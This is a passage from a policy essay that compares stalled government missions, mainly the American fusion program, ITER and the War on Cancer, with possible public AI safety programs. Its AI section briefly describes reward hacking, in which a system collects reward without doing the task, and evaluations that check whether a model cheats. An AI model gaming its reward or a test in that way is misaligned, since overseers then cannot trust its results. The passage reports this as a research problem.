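# What stalled government technology missions predict about public AI safety programs

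## Mission programs, their failures and public AI safety work

Governments sometimes announce a technical goal, budget for it, and pay scientists, companies or their own laboratories to reach it. Apollo put Americans on the Moon this way in 1969, but the War on Cancer, which the United States began in 1971, has not cured cancer. *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) points out that advocates of both programs cited the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, as a precedent. People now often cite it in discussions of artificial intelligence too. The question is whether a government program to solve AI safety would reach its goal, as Apollo did, or fall short, as the War on Cancer has.

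People have already proposed such programs, but with different goals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) called for a crash effort on safety, arguing that policymakers could not wait for the usual interagency process. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026), a critique of the nuclear comparison, quotes a 2024 report to Congress that recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. A forecast for a program to make AI safe may be badly wrong for a program to acquire advanced AI first, and vice versa.

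### What a mission program is

A mission program is a government effort that sets a stated technical goal and funds work chosen to reach it. Many people use the term more loosely. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has studied more than 40 mission policies containing 241 active missions. Its *Forging New Frontiers in Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* also warns of "mission-washing", which means calling an ordinary policy a mission to benefit from the term's popularity. "Moonshot" is also used loosely. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots* describes it as a marketing term for ambitious science, and says a real moonshot should have both a clear goal and a clear route to it.

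Apollo and the Manhattan Project fit the narrow definition but are unusual examples of it, for reasons given in *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012). Both programs aimed at one particular capability and ended once they had it. The federal government paid for all of the research, and the agency that paid was also the customer, so nobody had to persuade an outside buyer to adopt the result. Most of the problems that governments now want to solve are very different. With climate change, for instance, private companies and other governments decide whether to use a new technology, which has to compete with older ones backed by powerful interests. Foray, Mowery and Nelson conclude that Manhattan and Apollo are the wrong models for such problems, though they still think well-designed missions can be very valuable.

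### Why governments start them

The standard economic argument comes from Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Suppose a company runs tests and discovers that some metal resists high heat. Everyone who then uses the metal for that property is using the discovery, and so is the next inventor who looks for heat resistance in chemically related metals. The company couldn't charge all of them under any workable patent law. Research is also risky, and insuring a company against failure would weaken its incentive to succeed. For these reasons, Arrow expected free markets to underinvest in research, especially basic research, whose only use is as an input to more research.

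Later estimates support him. *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) cites a study of three decades of data on American firms, which put the return to society from research at about 60%, against about 15% for the firm that pays for it. Research can also benefit a firm more than it benefits society. A drug company can spend billions on a product barely better than its rival's and capture nearly the whole market, which is good for shareholders but does little for patients. The evidence reviewed in the paper suggests that, on the whole, the benefits of research to others outweigh this effect.

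This argument supports funding research in general, which a tax credit would do. A mission, in which officials choose the goal, needs further justification, and economists tend to be skeptical because lobbyists may steer the choice. Bloom and colleagues reply that some problems, such as climate change, are pressing enough to justify a mission in themselves, and that a vivid goal can win money from a legislature that would never vote the same sum for "more research". The second point seems true but also a little worrying, since a goal that attracts money need not be one that anybody knows how to reach.

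Governments also start missions in response to crises, when the public wants to see them act and a mission with a name and a target is easy to see. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) describes crisis problems as urgent, high-stakes and often unanticipated. In June 1940, days after Paris fell, President Roosevelt created a committee for military research with eight members, no other staff and no precedent to follow. Its successor, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, spent about $536 million at the prices of the time, through more than 2,500 contracts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American policymakers called for a Manhattan Project for vaccines.

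AI safety fits this reasoning fairly well. A company that discovers how to make AI systems more reliable cannot keep the whole benefit, and it would bear only part of the harm if its systems did great damage. People disagree more about whether there is a crisis.

### Six ways to fail

If a government announced a Seawater Mission to supply drinking water from the sea at the price of river water within ten years, the mission could go wrong in at least six ways.

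| Failure | What happens | In the Seawater Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | An easier or different goal replaces the stated one, while the program's name and budget go on | In year six the ministry switches to cleaning river water and keeps the name |
| Political capture | Decisions come to serve officials, districts or firms with a stake in the program instead of its stated goal | The first plant goes to the budget chairman's district, which has no coast |
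| Metric gaming | A reported figure improves, by design or by accident, without an improvement in what it stands for | The cost per liter halves because the accountants have moved the electricity bill elsewhere |
| Premature scale-up | The program pays for large plants or systems before anyone has done the research they depend on | The ministry orders twelve plants while the laboratory's filter still clogs within a week |
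| Funding collapse | A change in prices, politics or public mood, and not a technical result, brings a sharp cut or closure | Three wet winters fill the reservoirs and parliament cancels the program |
| Science not ready | The goal depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, and money cannot buy it on schedule | The plan needs a filter that never clogs, and no chemist knows whether one can exist |

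In practice, premature scale-up and unready science often occur together, though only the scale-up is a decision that someone could have made differently. *Can the Cancer Moonshot do what's promised* (2016), a post on the medical blog Respectful Insolence, attacked the comparison between cancer and the Moon landing on the grounds that the science of cancer wasn't ready. Physicists in the 1960s already understood what a landing required, so the remaining needs were mostly engineering and money.

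Building early can sometimes work. Gross and Sampat recount that the wartime atomic project scaled up several sites and methods for enriching uranium before anyone knew which would produce enough. Strictly speaking, this was premature scale-up, but it worked. It helped that the project backed several methods at once and that the war had made delay extremely dangerous. Neither is true of a peacetime program that bets on a single design.

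User groups can capture a program without any corruption. Foray and colleagues want program managers to understand their users and talk to them often, but they also cite American agricultural research as an example of how powerful user groups can take over the agenda. They expect a program dominated by established companies to favor small, near-term improvements to existing products. Capture is hard to spot from inside a program because there is no sharp line between listening to users and working for them.

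Metric gaming can be just as mundane. Bloom and colleagues mention a study of Chinese companies that relabeled other expenses as research after a change in the tax rules, so reported research spending rose more than actual research spending. In missions, an accidental version is probably more common, where an honest official reports the number that is available and it gradually becomes a worse measure of progress toward the goal.

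Goal drift also has to be identified carefully, because a program should change its plans when it learns something. The organizers of a prize for fuel-efficient cars, which Foray and colleagues discuss, revised the criteria for winning several times, but this alone doesn't show that they drifted from their goal. A program has drifted when it stops pursuing what it promised and keeps collecting money under the old promise.

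A mission can suffer as soon as people expect its funding to collapse. According to Foray and colleagues, unstable goals and budgets have been a crucial weakness of American energy research, partly because private investors hold back when they expect the government to lose interest. Investors have reason to expect this, since the OECD found that by 2024 many governments were already turning from social challenges toward competitiveness and defense, before their missions had had time to show results.

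### Three standards of failure

Calling a mission a failure requires saying what it failed at. If the Seawater Mission delivers its cheap water in year fourteen, it has reached its goal but missed the promised date. If it never delivers, it has missed the goal. If it delivers on time but at ten times what the water is worth, it has failed on cost.

A program can fail by one of these standards and pass by another. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, carried paying passengers for decades. Bloom and colleagues still list it among the often-cited failures of government, and *Mission-oriented innovation*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, calls it an object lesson in how the wrong kind of mission distorts funding. Their complaint is about cost. Apollo met its goal on time, but at its height it cost roughly 0.4% of American GDP a year, which would be about $100 billion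 today, according to Lawfare, a site on law and security. That was perhaps worth it if the aim was to land on the Moon, but Bloom and colleagues think the money could surely have produced more innovation elsewhere.

The cost standard is the hardest of the three to apply. A study of hybrid corn found that each dollar of research was returning 700% a year by 1955, but its author compared this to calculating the return on a successful oil well without counting the dry holes. Moonshots are harder still to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Verdicts on cost therefore deserve less confidence than verdicts on whether a program met its target dates, which anyone can check.

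Finishing on time may matter more for AI safety than it usually does. A cancer cure that arrives ten years late still cures people from then on, but a method for controlling dangerous AI systems might arrive after the systems it was meant to control, when it could be too late to help.

### What a public AI safety program could be

Developers train an AI model on data and feedback rather than writing out its behavior line by line, so it may learn something other than what they intended. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including where they cannot check what it does. Most of the difficulty lies in those cases, because people can correct mistakes they notice.

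*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who argued that work on alignment has to come before superintelligent machines because the outcome could be catastrophic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned this concern into a research agenda. One of its five problems is reward hacking, a form of metric gaming in which a system collects its reward without doing the task properly. Another is how to supervise work that is impractical for people to check in full. Alignment is a core part of AI safety but not all of it, since a perfectly obedient model could still help a criminal plan a cyberattack.

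An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The tester might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, or give it a chance to cheat and see whether it does. Such tests are useful, but a good score is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes safety research as proving a negative, because the researcher has to show that certain harms will never occur, while most AI research only has to show that a system can do something. Some critics call it "safetywashing" to treat benchmark scores as if they were safety.

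Public AI safety programs differ greatly from Apollo in who controls the technology. NASA owned the rocket, while a government that wants safe AI mostly wants it from frontier labs, the private companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Gibbons observes that the chief executives of these companies personally decide whether to release models that could eventually contribute to harming millions of people.

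A public AI safety program is a government-run or government-funded effort to test AI systems for danger or to research how to make them safe. A government could set up at least three kinds of program, and they would probably fail in different ways.

A government could create a body that tests AI labs' models and reports the results. This is cheap and avoids the risk of building a giant plant too early. But the body risks capture if it depends on the labs for access to their models, and it risks metric gaming because its main product is test results. The next government could also easily close a small new office.

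A government could pay universities, companies or its own scientists to work on alignment. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their arrangements, counts dedicated research funding separately from having a national safety institution or program, and a country can have either without the other. The obvious danger is that the science isn't ready. The government also has to choose between funding basic understanding and funding quick fixes. Foray and colleagues describe a similar dispute at the US National Institutes of Health, where members of Congress and patient lobbies have pressed for work on particular diseases and many scientists have wanted the money to go to basic biology. Even when the research succeeds, AI labs still have to use it.

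The government could also build advanced AI itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyzes a scenario in which the United States takes direct control of developing AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Its first recommendation is to keep assessing whether the project is on track to control systems smarter than humans. This option would most resemble the Manhattan Project, and the government would not have to persuade companies to adopt safety methods because it would be the one using them. It would also carry the greatest risk of premature scale-up. Goal drift would be another serious danger, since a government that started the project for the sake of safety could easily come to care more about building advanced AI first.

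Fusion power, the War on Cancer, synthetic fuels and the Strategic Defense Initiative (an American plan to stop nuclear missiles) are worth comparing because each had an easily stated technical goal and years of public funding, yet fell short of what its backers promised. Because all four disappointed, they can show how missions stall but not how often. Correcting for that requires a comparison with missions that delivered.

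## Fusion energy, 1951 to 2026

Fusion is the oldest of the four missions. Its goal is a power station that gets its heat by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. The American government began funding the work in 1951, and 75 years later no fusion machine anywhere has supplied electricity to a grid.

### What fusion requires

The easiest fusion fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at high speed, which takes a temperature of around 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have broken up into nuclei and electrons. The plasma would cool as soon as it touched a wall, so most machines use magnetic fields to hold it away from the walls. The most successful design so far is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets.

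Besides being hot, the plasma must be dense enough for its nuclei to collide often, and it must keep its heat long enough, a quantity called the confinement time, for fusion to replace the energy that leaks away. Whether it does depends roughly on the product of temperature, density and confinement time, so a machine that is weak in one can compensate with another. A tokamak holds a plasma far thinner than air for a second or more. A laser machine crushes a pellet of fuel until it is denser than lead, and the burn lasts less than a billionth of a second.

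This requirement is the Lawson criterion. In *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2021) compare a broad range of past and present experiments against it. They warn that it is only one of many equally important factors in whether a design could become a commercial power station. A power station also has to make its own tritium, for instance, and run for most of the year.

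### Gain at the fuel and gain at the wall socket

The usual measure of progress is Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy the machine delivers to the fuel. About a fifth of the energy from fusing deuterium and tritium stays in the plasma as heat, and neutrons carry off the rest. At Q = 5, therefore, the plasma heats itself as much as the machine heats it.

On December 5, 2022, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, became the first machine to pass Q = 1. The laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules, so Q was about 1.5. But the laser drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

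For a power station, the important ratio is electricity out over electricity in:

electricity gain = Q × efficiency of the laser × efficiency of turning heat into electricity

NIF's laser turned about 0.7% of its electricity into light on the target. If a steam plant had then turned 40% of the heat back into electricity, the 2022 shot would have returned about 0.4% of the electricity it used. Breaking even would take a Q of about 370 with that laser and about 17 with a laser that was 15% efficient, which is still more than ten times the 2022 result.

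NIF's main purpose is nuclear weapons research, and its builders never tried to make the laser efficient. The physicists also reported both numbers. But the phrase in the headlines was "net energy gain," which most readers would take to mean that the machine made more energy than it used.

### The American program

In March 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that his country had achieved controlled fusion. The claim was false, but it prompted the Princeton astronomer Lyman Spitzer to think about how to achieve it, and within months the US Atomic Energy Commission was funding his work. The commission kept its fusion research, soon named Project Sherwood, classified until 1958.

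In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. But plasmas lost heat much faster than physicists had hoped. The outlook improved after Soviet scientists reported far better results from their tokamaks in 1968, and American laboratories switched to the Soviet design.

By the mid-1970s, an oil crisis had made new energy sources urgent. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), laid out five ways to proceed, each with its own level of funding and date for a demonstration reactor. Such a reactor was one that could lead readily to commercial plants.

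| Path | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 until it opens (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort | Might never come | No total |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

A faster program was supposed to cost less, up to a point. Path IV would cost less than path II mainly because the government would run the laboratories for twelve fewer years. ERDA acknowledged that a faster pace could also bring more risk, which it couldn't quantify.

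Congress more or less chose the date of path III. The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed in October 1980, called for an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant around the turn of the century. Under the Act, the fusion budget was to double within seven years, but Congress still had to approve the money each year. Oil prices fell over the next few years, and the Reagan administration came to office believing that industry should pay for demonstration plants.

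The federal plan soon changed to match. The Office of Energy Research (1985), which ran the Department of Energy's fusion program, tied its new plan to national priorities for basic and applied research and described fusion as a "future energy option". A year later ERAB (1986), the department's outside advisory board, noted that the plan did not explicitly extend to a prototype demonstration plant. This looks a lot like goal drift, since the demonstration plant was the purpose of the 1980 Act, although the department made the change in public.

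### The machine that never ran

The Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B) suffered most visibly from the change. A magnetic mirror holds plasma in a straight tube, with stronger fields at the ends to turn escaping particles back. It was the main American alternative to the tokamak, but it leaked plasma. In 1976 designers expected a mirror reactor to reach a Q of only 1.0 to 1.1, and ERDA thought a Q two or three times as high would make the engineering far easier.

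Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion* reports that in 1977 the laboratory started building a large mirror machine and won approval for a smaller one to test an improved layout. The smaller machine did well, so Livermore substantially redesigned the large one while building it. The large machine ended up with a vacuum vessel 58 meters long and the largest set of superconducting magnets in the world. It cost $372 million, more than anything the laboratory had built before.

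Livermore dedicated the MFTF-B fusion machine on February 21, 1986, and put it into storage the next day, according to LastTechAge's *The MFTF-B story* (2013), a blog post by a former tokamak physicist. Pete Stark, a California congressman, had pleaded with a House subcommittee that month to save it. *Fusion's $372-million mothball* (1987), an article in *Science*, attributed the decision to budget restrictions.

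Some physicists have since argued that mirrors lost to tokamaks on performance. LastTechAge rejects this and says the competition never happened. The dispute is hard to settle now because the government declined to fund tests of whether the mirror machine worked after paying to build it.

### Was it only the money?

Fusion scientists often reply to jokes about their missed dates by pointing out, correctly, that the program never received funding at the rate those dates assumed. The American magnetic fusion budget peaked in 1984 at about $470 million, or roughly $300 million in 1978 dollars. That year, path III required about $650 million, and even the slower path II required $413 million.

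The gap then widened. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reviewed plans for the next big American tokamak, which would have cost about $700 million. Congress never funded it, and cut the fusion budget by about a third for 1996. By 1997 the budget was around $230 million, or roughly $100 million in 1978 dollars. Under Path III, it would have been about $700 million that year, and the demonstration reactor would have been nearly finished.

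So the United States ended up closest to path I, on which ERDA had warned that a practical fusion system might never arrive. The 1976 plan has held up very well as a forecast of what low funding would do.

But path III might not have worked. Tokamak plasmas in 1976 had reached electron temperatures of 1 to 2 kiloelectronvolts, or roughly 10 to 20 million degrees, while a reactor needed about 10 kiloelectronvolts. Theory predicted that the way plasma loses heat would change significantly just above the tested range, and ERDA was relying on a new machine at Princeton to explore this. So ERDA had set a date for a power plant before anyone had produced the conditions the plant would need. The planners knew this and scheduled a review for 1979. If the physics looked poor, they would reassess in 1982 instead of building the next large tokamak.

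Fusion plasmas behaved in ways that no schedule drawn up in 1976 could have properly allowed for. A welcome surprise came in 1982, when physicists discovered that a plasma with enough heating can suddenly settle into a calmer state, called H-mode, that holds its energy much better. Lee (2026), in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, reports that researchers in Switzerland have only now found a reliable way to predict how much heating that takes. Disruptions were a less welcome surprise. In a disruption, a tokamak plasma abruptly loses confinement and dumps its energy into the machine, and designers of large tokamaks still worry about this.

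A machine that did get its money is a better test of the budget defense. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton was the centerpiece of the 1976 plan, which scheduled it to start by mid-1981. It started in December 1982, not very late by the standards of large physics projects. Its designers had hoped for a Q of about 1, but when it burned deuterium and tritium together in the 1990s, its best Q was about 0.27. Tight budgets may help explain the long wait for those experiments, but they don't easily explain a result so far below the target.

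American budgets also can't explain why other countries have no fusion power plants. ERDA estimated that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort. Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union also built large tokamaks, but none has built a power plant, though none spent at the rate of path III. The European machine JET set the tokamak record for Q in 1997, at about 0.67.

Lack of money is probably why most of the missing machines were never built. Whether they would have worked depends on physics and can't be inferred from the budget figures.

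### ITER

After the 1980s, the main public hope for fusion was a machine too expensive for one country. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea at their 1985 summit, and in 2006 the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed a treaty to build ITER, a giant tokamak in southern France. Its target is a Q of at least 10, with 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Those 50 megawatts don't include the electricity for the magnets and refrigeration, and ITER will not generate electricity.

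*Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that the project was originally expected to cost €5.9 billion and start in 2016. By 2016, the estimated construction cost was about €20 billion, and the members had agreed on a new schedule, which they replaced in 2024.

| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
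| Deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |
| End of the project | 2042 | 2059 |

The first row makes the latest delay look worse than it is. The 2025 date was for a brief test of little scientific value, whereas in 2034 a more complete machine will begin 27 months of research (ITER, 2024). ITER prefers to compare the dates for burning deuterium and tritium, which slipped by four years. That comparison is reasonable, but it leaves out the delays before 2016.

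Costs are even harder to compare. The 2024 changes added about €5 billion, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. Feore reports that Europe's contribution alone is now €25.8 billion, more than four times the original price of the whole machine, but the two figures cover different things. Science|Business' *Joint undertakings have mixed success securing private resources* notes that an earlier estimate of €21.2 billion for Europe included years of operation and eventual dismantling. There is also no reliable total because the members supply much of ITER as finished components, each at its own expense.

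This arrangement makes ITER hard to correct. Europe pays almost half of the construction cost and the other six members split the rest equally, but every member wants its own industry to make some of the advanced parts. A change to one component can therefore mean renegotiating work on several continents. Ending the project is even harder because, under the treaty, no member could give notice of withdrawal during the first ten years, a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost, and Europe, as host, cannot leave.

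Ordinary political pressure has had little effect on ITER. In April 2016 the European Parliament's budgetary control committee unanimously refused to recommend approving ITER's accounts, citing cost overruns, delays and mismanagement, according to EU Reporter's *MEPs refuse to sign off on budget for ITER nuclear fusion project* (2016). The project continued. Russia has kept its place in the project despite European sanctions over the war in Ukraine, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). France's nuclear safety authority did briefly halt assembly in early 2022 over radiation shielding, but it was enforcing safety law and had no say over whether ITER was worth the money.

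The same rigidity has protected ITER from being canceled, as MFTF-B was. The United States left the project in the late 1990s, before there was a treaty, and rejoined in 2003. If ITER had depended on yearly votes in one legislature, that legislature would quite possibly have canceled it by now.

Construction is going well. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of the plasma chamber's nine large sections almost six months early. They lowered the seventh into place in late November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). ITER (2025) described the project as somewhat ahead of schedule and below expected cost in both 2024 and 2025. The comparison is with the 2024 plan, and the project is still at least 18 years behind its original one.

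### Fusion in 2026

NIF has improved a great deal since its first success. In April 2025 it released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a Q of just over 4. By the calculation above, that would return about 1% of the electricity used. In August 2026 NIF was still the only machine to have passed Q = 1. Shankland (2026) acknowledged this in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, writing on behalf of CFS, which hopes to be next.

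That company is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, of Massachusetts. Its tokamak, SPARC, uses a new kind of superconducting magnet that produces much stronger fields, so the machine can be far smaller than ITER. In August the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, called SPARC "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Shankland, the company's head of content, expected it to start within months and gave its design target as a Q above 10. His confidence is weak evidence by itself, but the company has tested 13 of the main magnets, which had been the reviewers' chief worry. SPARC is also late. In 2021 the company was promising it for 2025.

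Other firms are further behind. Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research campus in New Mexico in August and signed a cooperation agreement with the federal nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2026). *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026) reports that investment has risen by that amount and that about 70% of fusion companies still expect private fusion to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. Firms that are raising money have a reason to give early dates.

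The American government now mostly tries to help private fusion companies. In 2023 the Department of Energy chose eight of them for a milestone program, with $46 million in initial funding. Each company agrees on technical targets with the department and collects its money only after reaching them. One of the eight, Realta Fusion, is developing a magnetic mirror, nearly forty years after Livermore put MFTF-B into storage.

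Paying for milestones is clearly better than paying for a whole machine up front. A company that misses its target costs the taxpayer little, and the department can back several designs at once. But the parties must choose milestones that lead to a power plant, and a company will prefer ones it expects to reach. The payments are also tiny compared with private investment, so the program probably has limited influence over what the companies do.

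In October 2025 the department published a roadmap that aims to help industry bring fusion to the grid by the mid-2030s but does not commit to a specific level of funding. The 1980 Act had the same basic problem. The European Commission was more careful in its strategy of December 2, 2026, which sets a 2034 deadline for having the regulations and financing in place. Feore notes that this is not a target for generating electricity.

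### Which failures fusion shows

Fusion is a clear case of funding collapse. The government shelved MFTF-B although no experiment had shown that it would fail, and no technical result explains the 1996 cut. The science was also not ready in 1976, but this is harder to see because the money ran out before physics problems could delay the schedule.

Together these two failures let the dates keep shifting without anyone having to admit a mistake. ERDA's dates depended on budgets it never received, so nobody could prove its planners wrong about the physics. ITER can't blame a lack of funding, since its members have kept paying, but each new schedule resets the baseline and gives it another chance to be on time.

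Q at the fuel is a sensible measure for physicists studying whether a plasma burns. When officials or companies present it as progress toward cheap electricity, they are gaming the metric, mostly by accident. A simple remedy would be to publish the amount of electricity drawn from the grid with every announcement of Q.

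## The War on Cancer, 1971 to 2026

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. Over the three budget years that the Act covered, the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency for cancer research, received about $1.4 billion of the nearly $1.6 billion that Congress had authorized. Fusion researchers never got the funding on which they had based their target dates, so the War on Cancer is a better test of whether money can speed up a science that isn't ready.

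### Mary Lasker's campaign

The mission began because of Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s and whose husband, an advertising executive, had died of cancer. Federal spending on medical research grew quickly until the late 1960s, when growth slowed. Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, describes how Lasker and her associates then looked for a way to speed up that growth again. In December 1969, a committee she had founded ran full-page newspaper advertisements with the words "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer," according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*.

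In 1970 the Senate appointed a panel of 26 consultants under Benno Schmidt, an investment banker. Lasker had the most influence over who sat on it. The panel called for a national plan to conquer cancer and a cancer agency independent of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NCI's parent body. It also asked for the annual budget to rise from $230 million to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976.

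Seven weeks later, Nixon called for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" and put men on the Moon, as quoted in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* He may not have cared much about cancer. Robin Scheffler, a historian of science, told KFF Health News that Nixon wanted to take the issue away from potential rivals in the 1972 election. Edward Kennedy, the bill's chief Senate sponsor, was the most obvious rival.

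Most biomedical scientists and the NIH opposed the plan. Rettig traces their view to 1945, when a medical advisory committee told the government, "Discovery cannot be achieved by directive." The committee had noticed that medical advances often came from unrelated fields, so it wanted broad support for basic science. This approach was hard to sell politically because basic science wasn't tied to a disease that killed people.

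The National Cancer Act of 1971 was a compromise that kept NCI inside the NIH but let its director send the president a budget that nobody in between could change. A panel of three presidential appointees would report any delays to the White House. The Act authorized $1.5 billion for research over three years and $90 million for cancer control, which meant bringing prevention, diagnosis and treatment to the public. Together, these sums make up the $1.6 billion that histories usually give. The money that arrived came to $1.4 billion, the sum of yearly figures that Schmidt gave in a speech reported by The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer policy. The administration held back part of the money until courts forced its release.

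The Act expressed the hope of hastening the time when doctors would have "more adequate preventive and therapeutic capabilities," but it didn't promise a cure or set a date. Many people nevertheless expected a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday, and held NCI to that deadline. History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50* (2021) attributes the promise of a cure by 1976 to Nixon, while other accounts attribute it to the mission's more enthusiastic supporters.

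### What nobody knew in 1971

In 1971, doctors recognized about a hundred varieties of cancer and knew that in all of them cells multiply out of control and can spread to distant parts of the body. Surgeons could often remove a solid tumor if they found it early. Drugs had recently raised the typical survival of children with acute leukemia from four months to about three years, which was a big reason for optimism.

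But nobody knew what turned a normal cell cancerous. Some scientists blamed chemicals and other exposures, and others blamed viruses. Schmidt later recalled that the depressing part of the job was that "we didn't know what any of those things were," referring to cancer and other diseases the NIH was studying. One member of his panel predicted that surgeons would help patients most in the near term, followed by drug specialists and, only in the long term, immunologists and geneticists. That forecast has proved much more accurate than the 1976 target date.

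Scientists now know that cancer comes from damage to genes that accumulates over years. Some of these genes normally promote cell growth, and others restrain it. *The Struggle Against Cancer*, from the National Academies, calls the early campaign a strange war because it wasn't clear who the enemy was. Planners in 1971 could not have listed the remaining steps to a cure.

### The bet on viruses

NCI's Virus Cancer Program might have succeeded despite this ignorance. If a virus caused human cancer, a vaccine might prevent it, just as vaccines had prevented polio before anyone fully understood the disease. NCI started the program with this hope in the 1960s, and it grew with the War on Cancer.

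The hope had some basis. In 1911 Peyton Rous had shown that a virus caused tumors in chickens, and in 1953 other scientists confirmed that a virus could cause leukemia in mice. Excitement then spread through the field, according to Carl Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*. Baker, who was NCI's director when the Act passed, had helped to design the program. His staff charted the whole search in advance and paid for it mainly through contracts, which buy specified work, rather than grants, which let scientists pursue their own questions. Contracts suited part of the job well, because researchers were struggling with contaminated viruses and mislabeled cells and needed a bulk supply of reliable ones.

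The search itself went less well. In *Steve Oroszlan*, a scientist from the program recalls a survey that tested cancer patients for adenoviruses, a common family of viruses that cause tumors in newborn hamsters. The results were negative, and the group moved on to another family.

By 1973 outside scientists had complained so much about the program that NCI's advisory board asked a committee led by the biologist Norton Zinder to review it. The committee reported in March 1974 that the program seemed to have become "an end in itself, its existence justifying its further existence." The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* summarized the findings. In one year the program had distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, six times what NCI spent on its other virology grants. Members of the groups that reviewed contracts generally held generous contracts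 themselves, and until June 1973 contractors had often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. Renewal was almost automatic, and some of the research was poor.

This was political capture by scientists rather than congressmen. Zinder's committee considered a viral cause for some human cancers probable and approved of the amount NCI was spending. But it recommended ending every contract within three years and making the holders compete with everyone else. According to the Cancer History Project, NCI replied that the basic issue was whether contracts were the best way to fund the work. That was a rather narrow reading of a report about conflicts of interest. In June 1974, The Cancer Letter's *National TV Attack On Cancer Program Gets Response From Schmidt* reported that the advisory board had decided to keep watch on the program.

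Tumor viruses then proved useful in a way the planners hadn't expected. In 1976 Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and a colleague reported that healthy bird cells contain a close relative of the gene that lets Rous's virus cause tumors. The virus had evidently picked up the gene from a chicken. So normal cells already carried genes that could cause cancer once altered. Biologists call the altered versions oncogenes, and much of modern cancer research starts from them.

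Baker thinks the Virus Cancer Program deserves a great deal of credit for this. He quotes James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, urging NCI in 1982 to point out "how well the public purse has, in fact, been used," now that human counterparts of viral oncogenes were turning up. Other scientists Baker quotes say the program's tools and training helped researchers identify the AIDS virus. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* adds that the Act accelerated work on animal viruses, which contributed to the first methods for splicing genes. Baker is defending his own program, and smaller grants might have produced the same discoveries. Still, the claim that the program supplied materials nobody else was producing in quantity is specific and seems likely.

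The original bet on viruses was also partly right. Hepatitis B and human papillomaviruses cause many liver and cervical cancers, and vaccines now protect against both viruses. But most cancers have no viral cause, so vaccines against viruses could not have been the general answer people hoped for.

### Screening before doctors were ready

NCI made a clearer mistake with breast cancer. In 1972 it joined the American Cancer Society, a large charity, in a screening demonstration project that eventually examined more than 270,000 women. There was good evidence for screening from an earlier study of 31,000 women, in which physical examination and X-ray had reduced breast cancer deaths by a third over five years.

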